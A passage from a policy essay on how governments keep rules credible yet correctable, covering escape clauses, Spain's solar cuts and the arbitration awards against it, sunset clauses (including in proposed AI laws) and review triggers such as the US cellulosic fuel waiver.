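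4. The fuel is worth €35 million a year to the public, which therefore gains €5 million a year.
5. Once the plant is running, the government could cut the payment to just over €20 million. The owner would still run the plant, because closing it would save nothing, and the public's gain would rise to almost €15 million.
6. The company foresees this and doesn't build, so the public gains nothing.

Both sides would be better off if the government could bind itself. The weakest step is the last one, because a government that wants other companies to invest later has a reason to keep its word. In practice, investors therefore treat reversal as a risk. If withdrawal would leave the plant with no margin, and the plant would otherwise run indefinitely, the company needs

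**annual margin = cost of the plant × (required return + yearly chance of withdrawal)**

| Yearly chance of withdrawal | Margin needed, € million | Total payment, € million | Public's yearly gain while the rule lasts, € million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 2% | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 5% | 13 | 33 | 2 |
| 7% | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| 10% | 18 | 38 | –3 |

A 5% chance each year amounts to a 40% chance over ten years. If the yearly chance is above 7%, the company needs more than the fuel is worth, so no bargain is possible. A plant with a limited life would need a higher margin at every level of risk, but the margin would still rise with the risk.

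### Promises with a way out

A government that remedied this by making its rules unchangeable would have to keep supporting a fuel that turned out to be harmful. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the political economist Susanne Lohmann analysed a compromise in which a government puts a strict central banker in charge of inflation but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty deters the government. In an extreme crisis the government would accept it, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. In Lohmann's model, this arrangement works better than either an unbreakable commitment or complete freedom.

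The same reasoning applies to the fuel plant. Suppose that each year researchers have a 4% chance of finding the fuel harmful, and that from then on it does €10 million of damage a year instead of €35 million of good.

- **Rigid rule.** The company faces no risk and accepts €28 million a year. The public gains €7 million a year until the discovery, but then loses €38 million a year for good (the payment plus the damage).
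- **Free discretion.** The government withdraws support if the fuel proves harmful, but might also do so when budgets are tight or ministers change. If that adds another 6% a year, the company needs €38 million, and nobody builds the plant.
- **Escape clause.** The government may withdraw only if an independent panel confirms the harm, and it must then refund the €100 million cost of the plant. The company again accepts €28 million. The public gains €7 million a year, minus an average of €4 million for the possible refund.

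| Arrangement | Yearly payment, € million | Value to the public today, € million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigid rule | 28 | –100 |
| Free discretion | 38 (no plant) | 0 |
| Escape clause | 28 | +25 |

The refund has to be large enough to discourage the government from breaking its promise while the fuel is still useful. Breaking it would save €8 million a year, which is worth €100 million today at an 8% interest rate, so a full refund removes the temptation. The refund must also be small enough that the government would still drop a harmful fuel. Keeping such a fuel for good would cost €475 million in today's money, so the government would keep it if dropping it cost more than that.

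If everyone trusts the panel, the clause works without a refund. The company would then ask for €32 million a year to cover the 4% risk, and the value to the public would still be €25 million. But the panel must rarely be wrong, because the public's gain would disappear if it wrongly reported harm in another 3% of years. A rigid rule would be better than no plant only if the chance of harm were below about 1.5% a year.

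Escape clauses can be too hard to use. The American fuel mandate allows a waiver for severe economic or environmental harm, but EPA refused one to Texas in 2008, when food prices were soaring, and to several states after the drought of 2012. Investors could therefore treat the mandate as almost rigid. Finland, by contrast, cut its 2022 obligation on fuel suppliers from 19.5% to 12% during that year's energy crisis. According to *The EU's support for sustainable biofuels in transport*, Finnish officials estimated that the cut lowered the price of diesel by about 10 cents a litre, and five other EU countries also adjusted their biofuel policies because of the war in Ukraine. The governments planned these changes as temporary, and the cause was obvious. But a cut decided on during a crisis gives investors less assurance than a condition written into the law beforehand.

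### Spain's cuts to solar and wind payments

Spain went much further by cutting payments it had already promised to investors. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025) describes the terms. From 2007, owners of wind and solar plants could choose either a fixed tariff per kilowatt-hour that rose with consumer prices or a premium on top of the market price. Spain set the rates so that solar thermal plants, which use the sun's heat to make steam, would earn up to 8% with the tariff and 7–11% with the premium.

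In 2013, during a debt crisis, Spain replaced both options with a payment meant to bring existing plants up to a "reasonable return" of 7.398% before tax. Officials calculated this rate, which looks close to the old one, over a plant's whole life, counting past income and using standard costs. A type of plant that had earned more than this rate in its early years therefore received less later. Spain also limited the hours it paid for, allowed the rate to be reviewed every six years, and automatically moved every existing plant to the new scheme.

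Spain's case fits Kydland and Prescott's argument even better than the case of a fuel-burning plant does. Sunlight and wind are free, so once the plants were built, their owners had good reason to keep them running at almost any price. Spain kept its goal of supporting renewable energy, but investors could no longer rely on the payments it had promised them. Spain also made the main change by emergency decree, which gave investors little warning.

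Foreign investors sued Spain under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement that protects energy investments. Spain has lost 27 of 52 claims, according to Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026). One tribunal awarded €101 million to the investment firm Antin over two solar thermal plants near Granada. Another awarded €106.2 million to Eurus, a Toyota subsidiary that had invested in wind power. Silván and Manzanedo (2025) note in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* that investors who sued in Spain's own courts over its 2010–2014 reforms lost almost every case. Investors' protection therefore depended largely on whether they could use the treaty.

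The companies count 27 unpaid awards worth about €1.75 billion, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the total above €2.3 billion with interest and legal costs. Daily Jus counts 15 to 24, worth about $1.5 billion. Spain has paid only one award, about €32 million including interest, to the Japanese company JGC in June 2025.

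Creditors have asked courts in many countries to enforce the awards.

| Country | Outcome | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Federal Court ordered Spain to pay four awards | About €469 million |
| United States | 13 judgments against Spain by October 2026 | About €935 million |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court rejected Spain's claim of immunity in March 2026 | €101 million before interest (Antin) |
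| Singapore | Court rejected Spain's appeal in October 2026 | €291 million |
| Belgium | Court lifted a creditor's seizure in October 2026 | €75 million |
| Sweden | Appeal court declared an award invalid | Not given |

These amounts overlap, because a creditor can pursue one award in several countries. NextEra, an American energy company, has pursued its award, about €291 million, in Australia, the United States and Singapore. Europa Press' *La Justicia de EE.UU. condena a España al pago de 110 millones* (2026) lists nine awards, ranging from BayWa's €24.6 million to NextEra's. Four more American judgments added €98.1 million in October, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026).

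Creditors are now trying to collect in the United States. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's case in June 2026. In August, a federal judge let two investors start seizing Spanish assets to collect an award of more than $156 million (Mealey's, *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says*, 2026).

The EU's Court of Justice, however, has ruled that an investor from one EU country cannot take another EU country to arbitration under the treaty, because this removes questions of EU law from EU courts. The Commission also says that Spain never sought state-aid approval for the 2007 scheme, and decided in March 2025 that paying Antin would itself be illegal aid. On this view, Spain cannot legally pay what courts outside the EU order it to pay. The Belgian court took a similar view when it released air-traffic fees owed to Spain's public operator Enaire (Ponce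 de León, 2026, *La justicia belga da la razón a España*).

That defence may be weakening. *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, rejected the government's main argument for not paying. The article appeared in an outlet critical of the government, and the court does not have to follow the advocate general's opinion.

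In the fuel plant example, a refund reassures the company only if it expects to receive the money. Antin won its award in 2018, and Spain still hasn't paid it. Spain's obligation to compensate was therefore too uncertain to deter the cuts, and payment has taken too long to reassure the next investor.

It is harder to say how much investment Spain lost because of the cuts. Companies built almost no new wind or solar capacity in Spain from 2014 to 2017, but the government had also stopped offering support to new plants in 2012, which would explain much of the fall. Construction surged from 2019, once solar panels had become cheap enough to pay for themselves. Lost credibility probably matters most while a technology still depends on a government's promise, which is also when governments tend to use mandates.

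### Protecting plants that already exist

Germany also found its solar tariffs too generous, but it cut them only for new plants. Each existing plant kept its original rate for 20 years. Investors could see that a new plant would earn less and decide not to build it. Keeping these promises was expensive, and households paid through a surcharge on their electricity bills until 2022.

Lawmakers changing a rule that applies to existing plants can give notice, exempt those plants or compensate their owners. In the fuel plant example, with a 5% chance of withdrawal each year, these protections would lower the margin the company needs.

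| Protection if the government withdraws support | Margin needed, € million a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.0 |
| Five years' notice | 10.8 |
| Refund of half the plant's cost | 10.5 |
| Ten years' notice | 9.7 |
| Full refund, or permanent exemption | 8.0 |

Longer notice is worth more. At an 8% interest rate, one more year of income is worth 7% as much as receiving that income forever, and 12 more years are worth 60% as much. France gave suppliers about one year's notice before it excluded palm fuel. The EU gave about 12 years, though it capped the amount it would support. The EU therefore protected refiners much better, but its longer notice also led to more land clearing for palm.

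An exemption protects investors most directly, but it also lets old plants keep doing harm. EU law requires an emissions saving of 50% from biofuel plants that were running by October 2015, 60% from those that opened between then and the end of 2020, and 65% from newer ones. Because the oldest plants face the lowest standard, their owners have a reason to keep them open. An exemption announced in advance can also start a rush to build before the deadline. The EU's state aid rules avoided some of this by stopping investment aid for food-based biofuel in July 2014 while letting governments subsidise the running of plants until 2021.

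Compensation stops the harm sooner because the plant can close, but taxpayers pay for a mistake the owners have already profited from. Companies that expect full compensation have less reason to check whether the fuel is harmful. An escape clause that pays only part of the loss would leave them with some of the risk. The right share depends on whether a company could have known about the harm when it invested. A company that opened a palm refinery after the Commission's 2010 study of land clearing had a weaker claim than one that invested in 2004.

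### What the EU's auditors found

In 2023 the European Court of Auditors concluded that unpredictable biofuel policy may make private investment riskier. The EU had published only one biofuel strategy, in 2006, and never updated it. Lawmakers had moved from promoting crop fuels to capping them, and policy after 2030 was unclear. The Commission proposed the 2023 revision of the Renewable Energy Directive about two weeks after the deadline for countries to apply the previous version. It also adopted detailed rules on forest biomass almost two years late, which left companies less time to prepare.

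Changes to the official lists of raw materials created another risk for investors. The Commission reviews these lists every two years and may add materials but not remove them, but adding a material to the list for mature technology could still take away much of its value to an investor. In December 2022, the Commission proposed adding several materials to that list, including brown grease and starch slurry, although some countries already treated them as raw materials for advanced fuel. Fuel made from them would then fall under the 1.7% cap and no longer count toward the advanced fuel target.

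The evidence that these rule changes reduced investment is weaker. In 2012 the EU offered €516.8 million to five advanced biofuel projects, and companies later withdrew four of them, worth €488 million. The auditors link only one withdrawal to uncertainty about EU rules, and only "potentially". They also cite the US Department of Agriculture, which lists both high costs and regulatory uncertainty as reasons companies don't invest in cellulosic fuel in Europe. In Romania, a straw ethanol plant with a €24.7 million EU grant was running below capacity because of technical problems, and its owner wrote off €227 million. The auditors' finding is plausible, but they don't estimate how much extra return investors demanded because of the changing rules.

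The European Commission replied that the laws it proposed in 2021 give investors the long-term view they need. It attributes the changes to "increased understanding of sustainability issues" and accepts the recommendation to plan beyond 2030. It is right that learning brings some instability. But lawmakers knew in 2009 that they had left land clearing unresolved, and they took six years to agree on a cap. New knowledge doesn't explain that delay, or rules that arrive two years late.

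### The cost of keeping a discredited rule

Keeping a rule that no longer makes sense can also damage credibility. Fifteen EU countries missed their binding 2020 target for renewable energy in transport, and by May 2023 the Commission had not started legal proceedings against any of them. The EU as a whole officially reached 10.2%, just above its target, but only because some fuels legally count twice and electricity for road vehicles counts five times. The auditors calculated that the share was 7.5% without these multipliers. Suppliers had also cut the emissions intensity of road fuel by an average of 5.5%, but including emissions from indirect land clearing lowers that figure to 3.3%. Anyone who learns this has reason to doubt the next official target, though the auditors did not measure public trust.

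Investors may also expect a discredited rule to end. Refusing to correct it then does little to reassure them, because they still require a higher return to cover the risk that it will be withdrawn. Whether they expect a rule to end depends on politics as much as on evidence. Researchers have disputed the climate benefit of American corn ethanol since 2008, but the mandate remains credible to producers because they can see that repeal bills keep failing.

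A late correction also affects more people. If lawmakers had limited palm oil soon after the Commission's 2010 study, fewer companies would have built plants that depended on it, and exempting or compensating them would have cost less.

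## Sunset clauses

One way to avoid a late correction is a sunset clause, which makes lawmakers renew a rule by a set date or lose it.

Some sunset clauses end a whole law. The 1994 American ban on certain assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Others end only specific powers, like those in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which applied to about half of the powers it gave the government against terrorism. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) also distinguish laws that expire automatically from those that depend on the legislature's approval. This approval can be positive (lawmakers must vote to keep the law) or negative (the law continues unless they object).

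Lawmakers can require a special majority for renewal, such as two-thirds, or an evaluation before the vote. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) separates clauses tied to a date from those tied to another condition, and ranks the conditional ones mainly by how much legal certainty they leave.

### Who has to act

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) explains that permanent and temporary laws differ formally only in what happens if nobody acts. The steps at which a bill can be blocked therefore help preserve a permanent law but make a temporary one harder to keep. Suppose 45 of the 100 American senators want to end a fuel mandate. If the mandate is permanent, it stays, because ending debate on a repeal usually takes 60 votes. If it has an end date, it expires, because its 55 supporters also lack the 60 votes needed to renew it.

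The idea of a sunset clause is older than the term. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in 1787, arguing that it would force Congress to debate the army regularly and give opponents a chance to warn the public.

Gersen adds three arguments about information. Lawmakers who decide in stages can use evidence that didn't exist at the start, which matters most when the first decision is likely to be wrong. After a frightening event, they can respond at once and put off the long-term commitment until the fear has faded. Lobbyists who know they will be back in a few years also have more reason to be truthful, since lawmakers can then punish them for earlier misleading claims.

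Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty from end dates may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, and so make them more certain in the long run.

### What an end date costs

The most serious objection for a technology mandate is weaker investment. Take the fuel plant from the last section, which costs €100 million. Its owner needs a margin of €8 million a year if support is certain, and the public gains nothing if the margin exceeds €15 million. If a successful renewal makes the support permanent, the owner needs these margins:

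| Chance of renewal | Margin with a ten-year clause, € million | Margin with a three-year clause, € million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 13.3 |
| 0% | 14.9 | 38.8 |

With a ten-year clause, the plant is just profitable enough to build even if everyone knows the support will end. With a three-year clause, it is worth building only if the owner thinks renewal is at least 41% likely. A permanent rule that the government has a 5% chance of withdrawing each year requires a margin of €13 million, which is more than a ten-year clause requires with even odds of renewal. An end date therefore needn't deter investors if it is far enough away and they can trust the government to leave the rule alone until then.

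End dates can also distort the evidence lawmakers are waiting for. Gersen notes that companies may rush to collect a temporary benefit, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. They may also put off costly changes in the hope that a temporary duty will lapse, which makes the duty look useless. Lawmakers could then renew the wrong rules and drop the right ones. Gersen concludes that lawmakers learn more from temporary laws when the evidence comes from outside sources, such as scientific research. The biofuel mandate meets this condition fairly well, since the evidence on land clearing came from researchers and not from how fuel companies responded to the mandate.

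Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, warns that badly designed trials of new rules, including "sandboxes" where companies test products under relaxed rules, have limited internal validity, meaning they can't reliably show whether the rule caused what followed. Ginsburg and colleagues point out that with a temporary law, people may pay to adapt twice, once when it starts and once when it ends, and lawmakers may draft it less carefully.

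James Madison worried in 1790 that expiring laws would bring intense lobbying before each deadline. Gersen is less worried, because a temporary favour is worth less to an interest group than a permanent one. But temporary favours also cost less to lobby for, which attracts smaller groups that could not have afforded permanent ones, so total lobbying could rise or fall.

Lawmakers may also renew a law out of habit. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Kysar (2011), a critic of sunset clauses, doubts that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Not all of Gersen's examples show renewal out of habit. Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it intensely debated renewing the PATRIOT Act.

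### The ethanol tax credit

American ethanol offers a natural comparison because the industry had support with an end date and support without one. From 2004, companies that blended ethanol into petrol received a federal tax credit of 51 cents a gallon, which Congress cut to 45 cents in 2008. The credit cost $5.16 billion in 2009, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget group. A 54-cent tariff kept out imported ethanol. The credit and the tariff ended on 31 December 2011, but the blending mandate, which had no end date, stayed.

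The ethanol tax credit's end date clearly helped its opponents. On 14 June 2011, a motion to take up a repeal of the credit failed in the Senate by 40 votes to 59, according to MapLight's *Koch Industries, Sierra Club Find Themselves on the Same Side* (2011). Two days later, 73 senators voted for another repeal amendment, but the bill that carried it never became law. The credit expired six months later without a vote. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Coalition Letter Against the Volumetric Ethanol Excise Tax Credit* had told Congress that it could save $25–30 billion over five years "by literally doing nothing".

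But the expiry date alone wasn't enough to end the credit. It had also been due to expire in December 2010, and Congress extended it for a year just before the deadline. The mandate was in force both times, so it can't explain why the results differed. Pressure to cut the deficit had grown by the second deadline, and IDFA's *U.S. Ethanol Subsidies Expire but Fuel Mandate Remains* attributes the credit's end to budget tightening, though IDFA is a dairy trade group that opposed the credit.

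The mandate helps explain why producers resisted so little. Fuel companies had to buy a set volume of ethanol with or without the credit, so ending it mostly moved costs from taxpayers to fuel companies and drivers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, called the credit duplicative for this reason, according to Senator Tom Coburn's briefing for an earlier repeal attempt, *Amendment 309*. Giberson's *Ethanol Industry Allows Its Politicians to Permit Expiration of Its Tax Credit* compares a Des Moines Register report that the industry had chosen to fall back on the mandate with a New York Times account that described a victory for environmentalists and fiscal conservatives.

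A spokesman for ethanol producers told CSNews that the industry may have been the only one in American history that "voluntarily let a subsidy expire". This is doubtful, since ethanol lobbyists were asking for five more years of the credit, according to the coalition letter. More likely, the producers wanted to keep the credit but could afford to lose it.

The comparison therefore can't show that an end date would have removed the mandate, because producers depended on it. Renewing a tax credit also adds billions to the federal deficit, and opponents can cite that figure. Drivers pay for a mandate at the pump, so renewing one appears to add no cost to the budget. An end date is probably a weaker check on a mandate than on a subsidy.

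### What state sunset reviews removed

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed. These laws put end dates on public bodies, such as licensing boards, and required a review before each renewal. They soon fell out of favor because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Gersen quotes the judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that states had abolished "only trivial regulations", which they would probably have repealed anyway.

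Texas has kept its system since 1977 and publishes its results. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, 603 reviews have led to these outcomes:

| Outcome | Number | Share of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abolished | 42 | 7% |
| Abolished, with functions moved or merged | 54 | 9% |
| Neither | 507 | 84% |

Texas Policy Research's *Understanding the Sunset Advisory Commission in Texas* objects that many of the abolished bodies were small, while larger ones with worse problems were often merged with others. In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire, but another department now runs the lottery.

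The reviews do much more than abolish bodies, however. Since 2001, Texas lawmakers have adopted 80% of the recommendations the commission has made to them. In two recent sessions they ended 68 kinds of licence, registration and permit held by over 100,000 people and businesses, including guard dog trainers. These figures are the commission's account of its own work, and nobody knows how many of the changes would have happened without it. Still, they suggest that a deadline is more likely to get lawmakers to amend a rule than to end it.

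Licensing is a useful test because licence holders defend a rule that keeps out competitors, much as ethanol producers defend their mandate. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched 40 years of state records and found only eight cases in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, two of them caused by courts. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths when it stopped licensing them, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers. Thornton and Timmons blame the rarity of de-licensing on lobbying by licence holders and the high cost of reviews.

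Only two of the eight cases clearly followed a sunset review. Both were in Colorado, which stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981 and egg candlers, who check eggs against a light, in 1994. The funeral director repeal looks worse now than it did in 2015, because Colorado decided in 2024 to license them again after scandals that included about 190 decaying bodies at one funeral home. A sunset review can lead lawmakers to repeal a rule that later turns out to be useful.

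### The lapse of a cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they shared signs of a cyberattack with each other or the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years. It expired on 30 September 2025, even though both parties, the industry and successive presidents supported it.

Congress restored the law after six weeks, until 30 January 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that it lapsed again for a few days before Congress renewed it until 30 September, retroactive to the original expiry. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, describes a further extension to 11 December. The law has had four end dates in under 15 months. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law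 through defense authorization*, reports that in November banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill.

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is blocking a long renewal of the law until Congress also bans officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His demand has little to do with how well the law works, and a House committee had voted unanimously to renew it for a decade. The end date gave Paul leverage that he would not have had with a permanent law.

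The harm seems modest so far. When the law first expired, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that companies might share less information. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining, which would be hard to detect. The short extensions and the retroactive renewal probably limited the damage, but companies sharing information during the first lapse could not have known that Congress would later protect them.

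The deadline didn't improve the law either, because lawmakers have been too busy renewing it to update it. Daniel would like new definitions to cover AI threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. But the February renewal left the law's substance unchanged, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes.

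### End dates in AI laws

Utah has used a sunset clause for AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 set up a state AI office and a programme in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. Lawmakers first set its repeal for May 2025, then moved the date to 1 July 2027 (Utah Legislature, 2025). Colorado used ordinary legislation to replace its 2024 AI law in May 2026 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). A state can therefore correct an AI law quickly without a sunset clause.

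In Congress, several proposals would put end dates on different things.

| Proposal | What would end | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Duties on developers of the most advanced models; the override of state AI laws; the powers of the federal AI standards centre | 3 years |
| S. 2938, introduced in September 2025 | A federal programme to evaluate advanced models | 7 years |
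| Senator Ted Cruz's "sandbox" bill of 2025 | Companies' waivers from federal regulations | About 10 years |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the end date for developers' duties, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the override, which would apply to frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. AI safety groups immediately objected to the override. The duties and the override would end on the same date. If both expire, the state laws can apply again, but companies would then have a strong incentive to lobby for renewing the override without the duties. If they succeeded, neither the states nor the federal government would regulate frontier safety.

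The U.S. Senate's *S. 2938* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, takes a more careful approach. Developers could not release a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the bill's compute threshold, without complying with its programme. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent rules within 360 days and update it every year. Lawmakers would therefore have a replacement to consider well before the programme ended.

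Cruz's bill puts the time limit on exemptions. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that the technology industry supports the bill. A company that wants to keep its exemption has to make the case for it, and the company knows best how it used the exemption.

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier argues that AI laws in general should have end dates. American rules require truckers who stop on the roadside to set out warning triangles. This makes little sense for a driverless truck, yet a proposal to allow warning lights instead is still waiting for approval. Frazier concedes that vague sunset clauses leave companies guessing, and that legislators may win over opponents by promising a review and then not carrying it out. Frazier proposes writing clear criteria into the law and having university researchers assess it before the vote. Frazier also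 favours sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the regulator can show that it has the staff to enforce it.

A sunset clause can increase lock-in when it applies to the power to correct a rule instead of the rule itself. The EU AI Act has no end date, but it limits the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts to five years from August 2024. The Commission can use this power to change the list of high-risk uses and the thresholds for models with systemic risk. The power renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires, so it will probably continue. If it ended, the Act's duties would remain, but the Commission would lose the fast way to correct them. Its yearly check of the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices would also stop, under the Act's *Article 112 Evaluation and Review*.

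### Which AI duties can bear expiry

A sunset clause can work for an AI duty if a lapse would do little harm, companies don't have to make large investments to comply, and useful evidence is likely to arrive before the end date. Reporting and documentation duties mostly meet these conditions. If one lapsed for six weeks, regulators would lose some data, but companies could file the missing reports later. A requirement to use one named technique, such as a particular watermark, is an even better candidate because the technique may soon be obsolete. Lawmakers could let that requirement expire and keep the underlying duty to make AI-generated content identifiable.

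A requirement to test AI models for safety before release is a poor candidate for a sunset clause. A developer whose model is ready two months before the end date could wait for the requirement to lapse, and a dangerous model released during a gap can't always be recalled. Opponents of the requirement could also use the deadline the way Paul has used the one in the cybersecurity law. If political support for the requirement depends on an end date, a long term like the seven years in S. 2938 is safer than three years, especially if existing duties continue until Congress has voted on a replacement.

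Protection for whistleblowers shouldn't expire for people who have already relied on it. Otherwise, an engineer who reports a danger just before the law expires could be dismissed for it soon afterwards. Sunset clauses also suit bans on practices such as social scoring poorly, because these bans rest mainly on a judgement about rights, which new evidence about the technology is unlikely to change.

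## Review clauses, triggers and delegated powers

A rule with no end date stays in force until somebody changes it. Lawmakers who want a rule to keep up with the evidence, but don't want to risk letting it lapse, can include a revision procedure in the law. The weakest procedures only require a report, while the strongest change the rule without a further decision.

| Provision | How it works | If officials do nothing |
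| --- | --- | --- |
| Review clause | An authority must evaluate the rule by a set date | The rule stays the same |
| Trigger for action | An authority must change the rule when a stated condition arises | The rule stays the same, but the authority breaks the law |
| Self-executing trigger | The rule changes when a stated condition arises | The rule changes anyway |
| Delegated power | An authority may amend parts of the rule without new legislation | The rule stays the same |

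A review clause, trigger or delegated power can fail in four ways. The data may be missing or old, the figure used to show whether the rule needs changing may measure the wrong thing, the authority may decide not to act, or another body may veto the change. EU palm oil policy failed in two of these ways, because the Commission didn't update its data in time and Parliament then blocked the act that would have repaired the rules.

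The two failures call for different remedies. The missed update had no automatic consequence, so palm exporters had to take the EU to the WTO to expose it. Lawmakers could have required a scientific body to publish new figures whenever the Commission missed its deadline. They could make a veto less damaging by requiring a separate act for each crop, so that a dispute over soy can't hold up a correction for palm.

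From 2012, Germany's solar tariffs had an automatic trigger that cut the rate for new plants without a vote each time. The rate fell by about 1% a month if installations over the previous year had roughly matched the planned capacity, and by up to 2.8% if they had far exceeded it. The same law would have ended support for most new plants once total capacity reached 52 gigawatts, but parliament abolished that limit in 2020, shortly before the country reached it. Lawmakers can therefore disable even an automatic trigger, but they have to do so openly and before it takes effect.

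### The American cellulosic fuel provisions

The 2007 American fuel law shows how a trigger can fail. It required 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010, rising to 16 billion in 2022. Congress knew that the industry might not grow that fast, so it added two safeguards.

The first is an annual waiver. If EPA projects that companies will produce less cellulosic fuel than the law requires for a year, it must cut the requirement to the projected amount. It may also cut the requirements for advanced fuel and total renewable fuel by up to the same volume. Whenever EPA uses this waiver, it must offer refiners credits that they can buy instead of the fuel. Before adjustment for inflation, the price per gallon is

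**credit price = the larger of $0.25 and ($3.00 − wholesale petrol price)**

A credit costs $1.00 when petrol is at $2.00 and $0.50 when petrol is at $2.50. A refiner who buys a gallon of petrol and a credit therefore pays about $3.00 either way, which limits what the mandate can cost.

The other safeguard resets the later volumes. If EPA waives at least 20% of a required volume for two years in a row, or at least 50% for a single year, it must issue a rule within a year that changes the volumes for all later years. Congress allowed no such changes for years before 2016.

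| Year | Required by the 2007 law, billion gallons | Required by EPA, billion gallons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 0.1 | 0.0065 |
| 2013 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 2016 | 4.25 | 0.23 |
| 2019 | 8.5 | 0.42 |
| 2022 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 2023 | No set volume | 0.84 |
| 2024 | No set volume | 1.09, later reduced |
| 2025 | No set volume | 1.38, later 1.21 |
| 2026 | No set volume | At most 1.75 |
| 2027 | No set volume | At most 1.78 |

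Figures in EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) imply upper limits on cellulosic fuel for 2026 and 2027. The total requirement leaves 10.82 billion gallons for advanced fuel in 2026 and 10.98 billion in 2027. Biodiesel and similar fuels take up 9.07 and 9.20 billion of that, leaving at most 1.75 and 1.78 billion for cellulosic fuel. Even at those limits, cellulosic fuel would reach only about 11% of the volume Congress planned for 2022.

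EPA waived over 90% of the cellulosic volume in the first year. In December 2015 it cut the volumes for 2014, 2015 and 2016 by 95–98%, so even on a generous reading of the law it owed a reset by the end of 2016. It drafted one in 2019 but never formally proposed it. EPA finally used the reset power in July 2022, for 2020 to 2022, the last three years in the law's table. The data were good and the condition was clear, but EPA didn't act for more than five years, while the statute kept listing volumes that nobody expected companies to produce.

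The annual waiver worked better, but it depends on forecasts. For 2012, EPA required 8.65 million gallons, and companies made about 20,000. A federal court struck down that requirement in 2013 because EPA had leaned towards encouraging the industry when it should have aimed for accuracy. EPA has since overestimated again. Production in 2025 fell 12% short of the requirement, which EPA didn't lower until April 2026. EPA warns that retroactive waivers make the market less certain, undermine confidence in its volumes and could discourage investment. It has changed its forecasting method, and it set volumes for two years this time instead of three because longer forecasts are more likely to need correcting. It published the 2026 volumes 17 months after the legal deadline.

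The indicator's meaning has also changed. Congress had hoped for fuel from straw, grasses and wood. In 2014 EPA decided that gas from sources such as landfills could count as cellulosic, and most of the cellulosic fuel that companies now supply is compressed or liquefied biogas. Its growth depends on how many vehicles can run on it. A reader who saw only the rising volumes could easily conclude that the original technology had succeeded.

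Even so, Congress chose the reset's conditions well. Suppose a fuel is doing fine, but errors in the data give it a 10% chance each year of appearing to fail. Over ten years, a trigger that needs one bad year would have a 65% chance of going off wrongly, compared with 8% for one that needs two bad years in a row. If the fuel really is failing and the data show this in 90% of years, waiting for the second bad year delays the trigger by about 15 months on average. The separate 50% condition avoids that delay when the failure is too large to be an error. But a second year of data helps only if the errors are independent. If the method is faulty, as critics say of some land-use models, it will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

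### The review of the EU's 2035 car rule

The reset had clear conditions, but no action followed. The EU's rule on new cars had the opposite problem, because its review clause led to a proposal for change even though no condition had been stated in advance.

A 2023 EU law requires new cars and vans to emit no carbon dioxide from the exhaust from 2035. It sets a performance standard, but in practice few vehicles other than battery and hydrogen ones can meet it. Lawmakers told the Commission to review the law in 2026 and propose amendments where appropriate, but they didn't specify what findings would justify an amendment.

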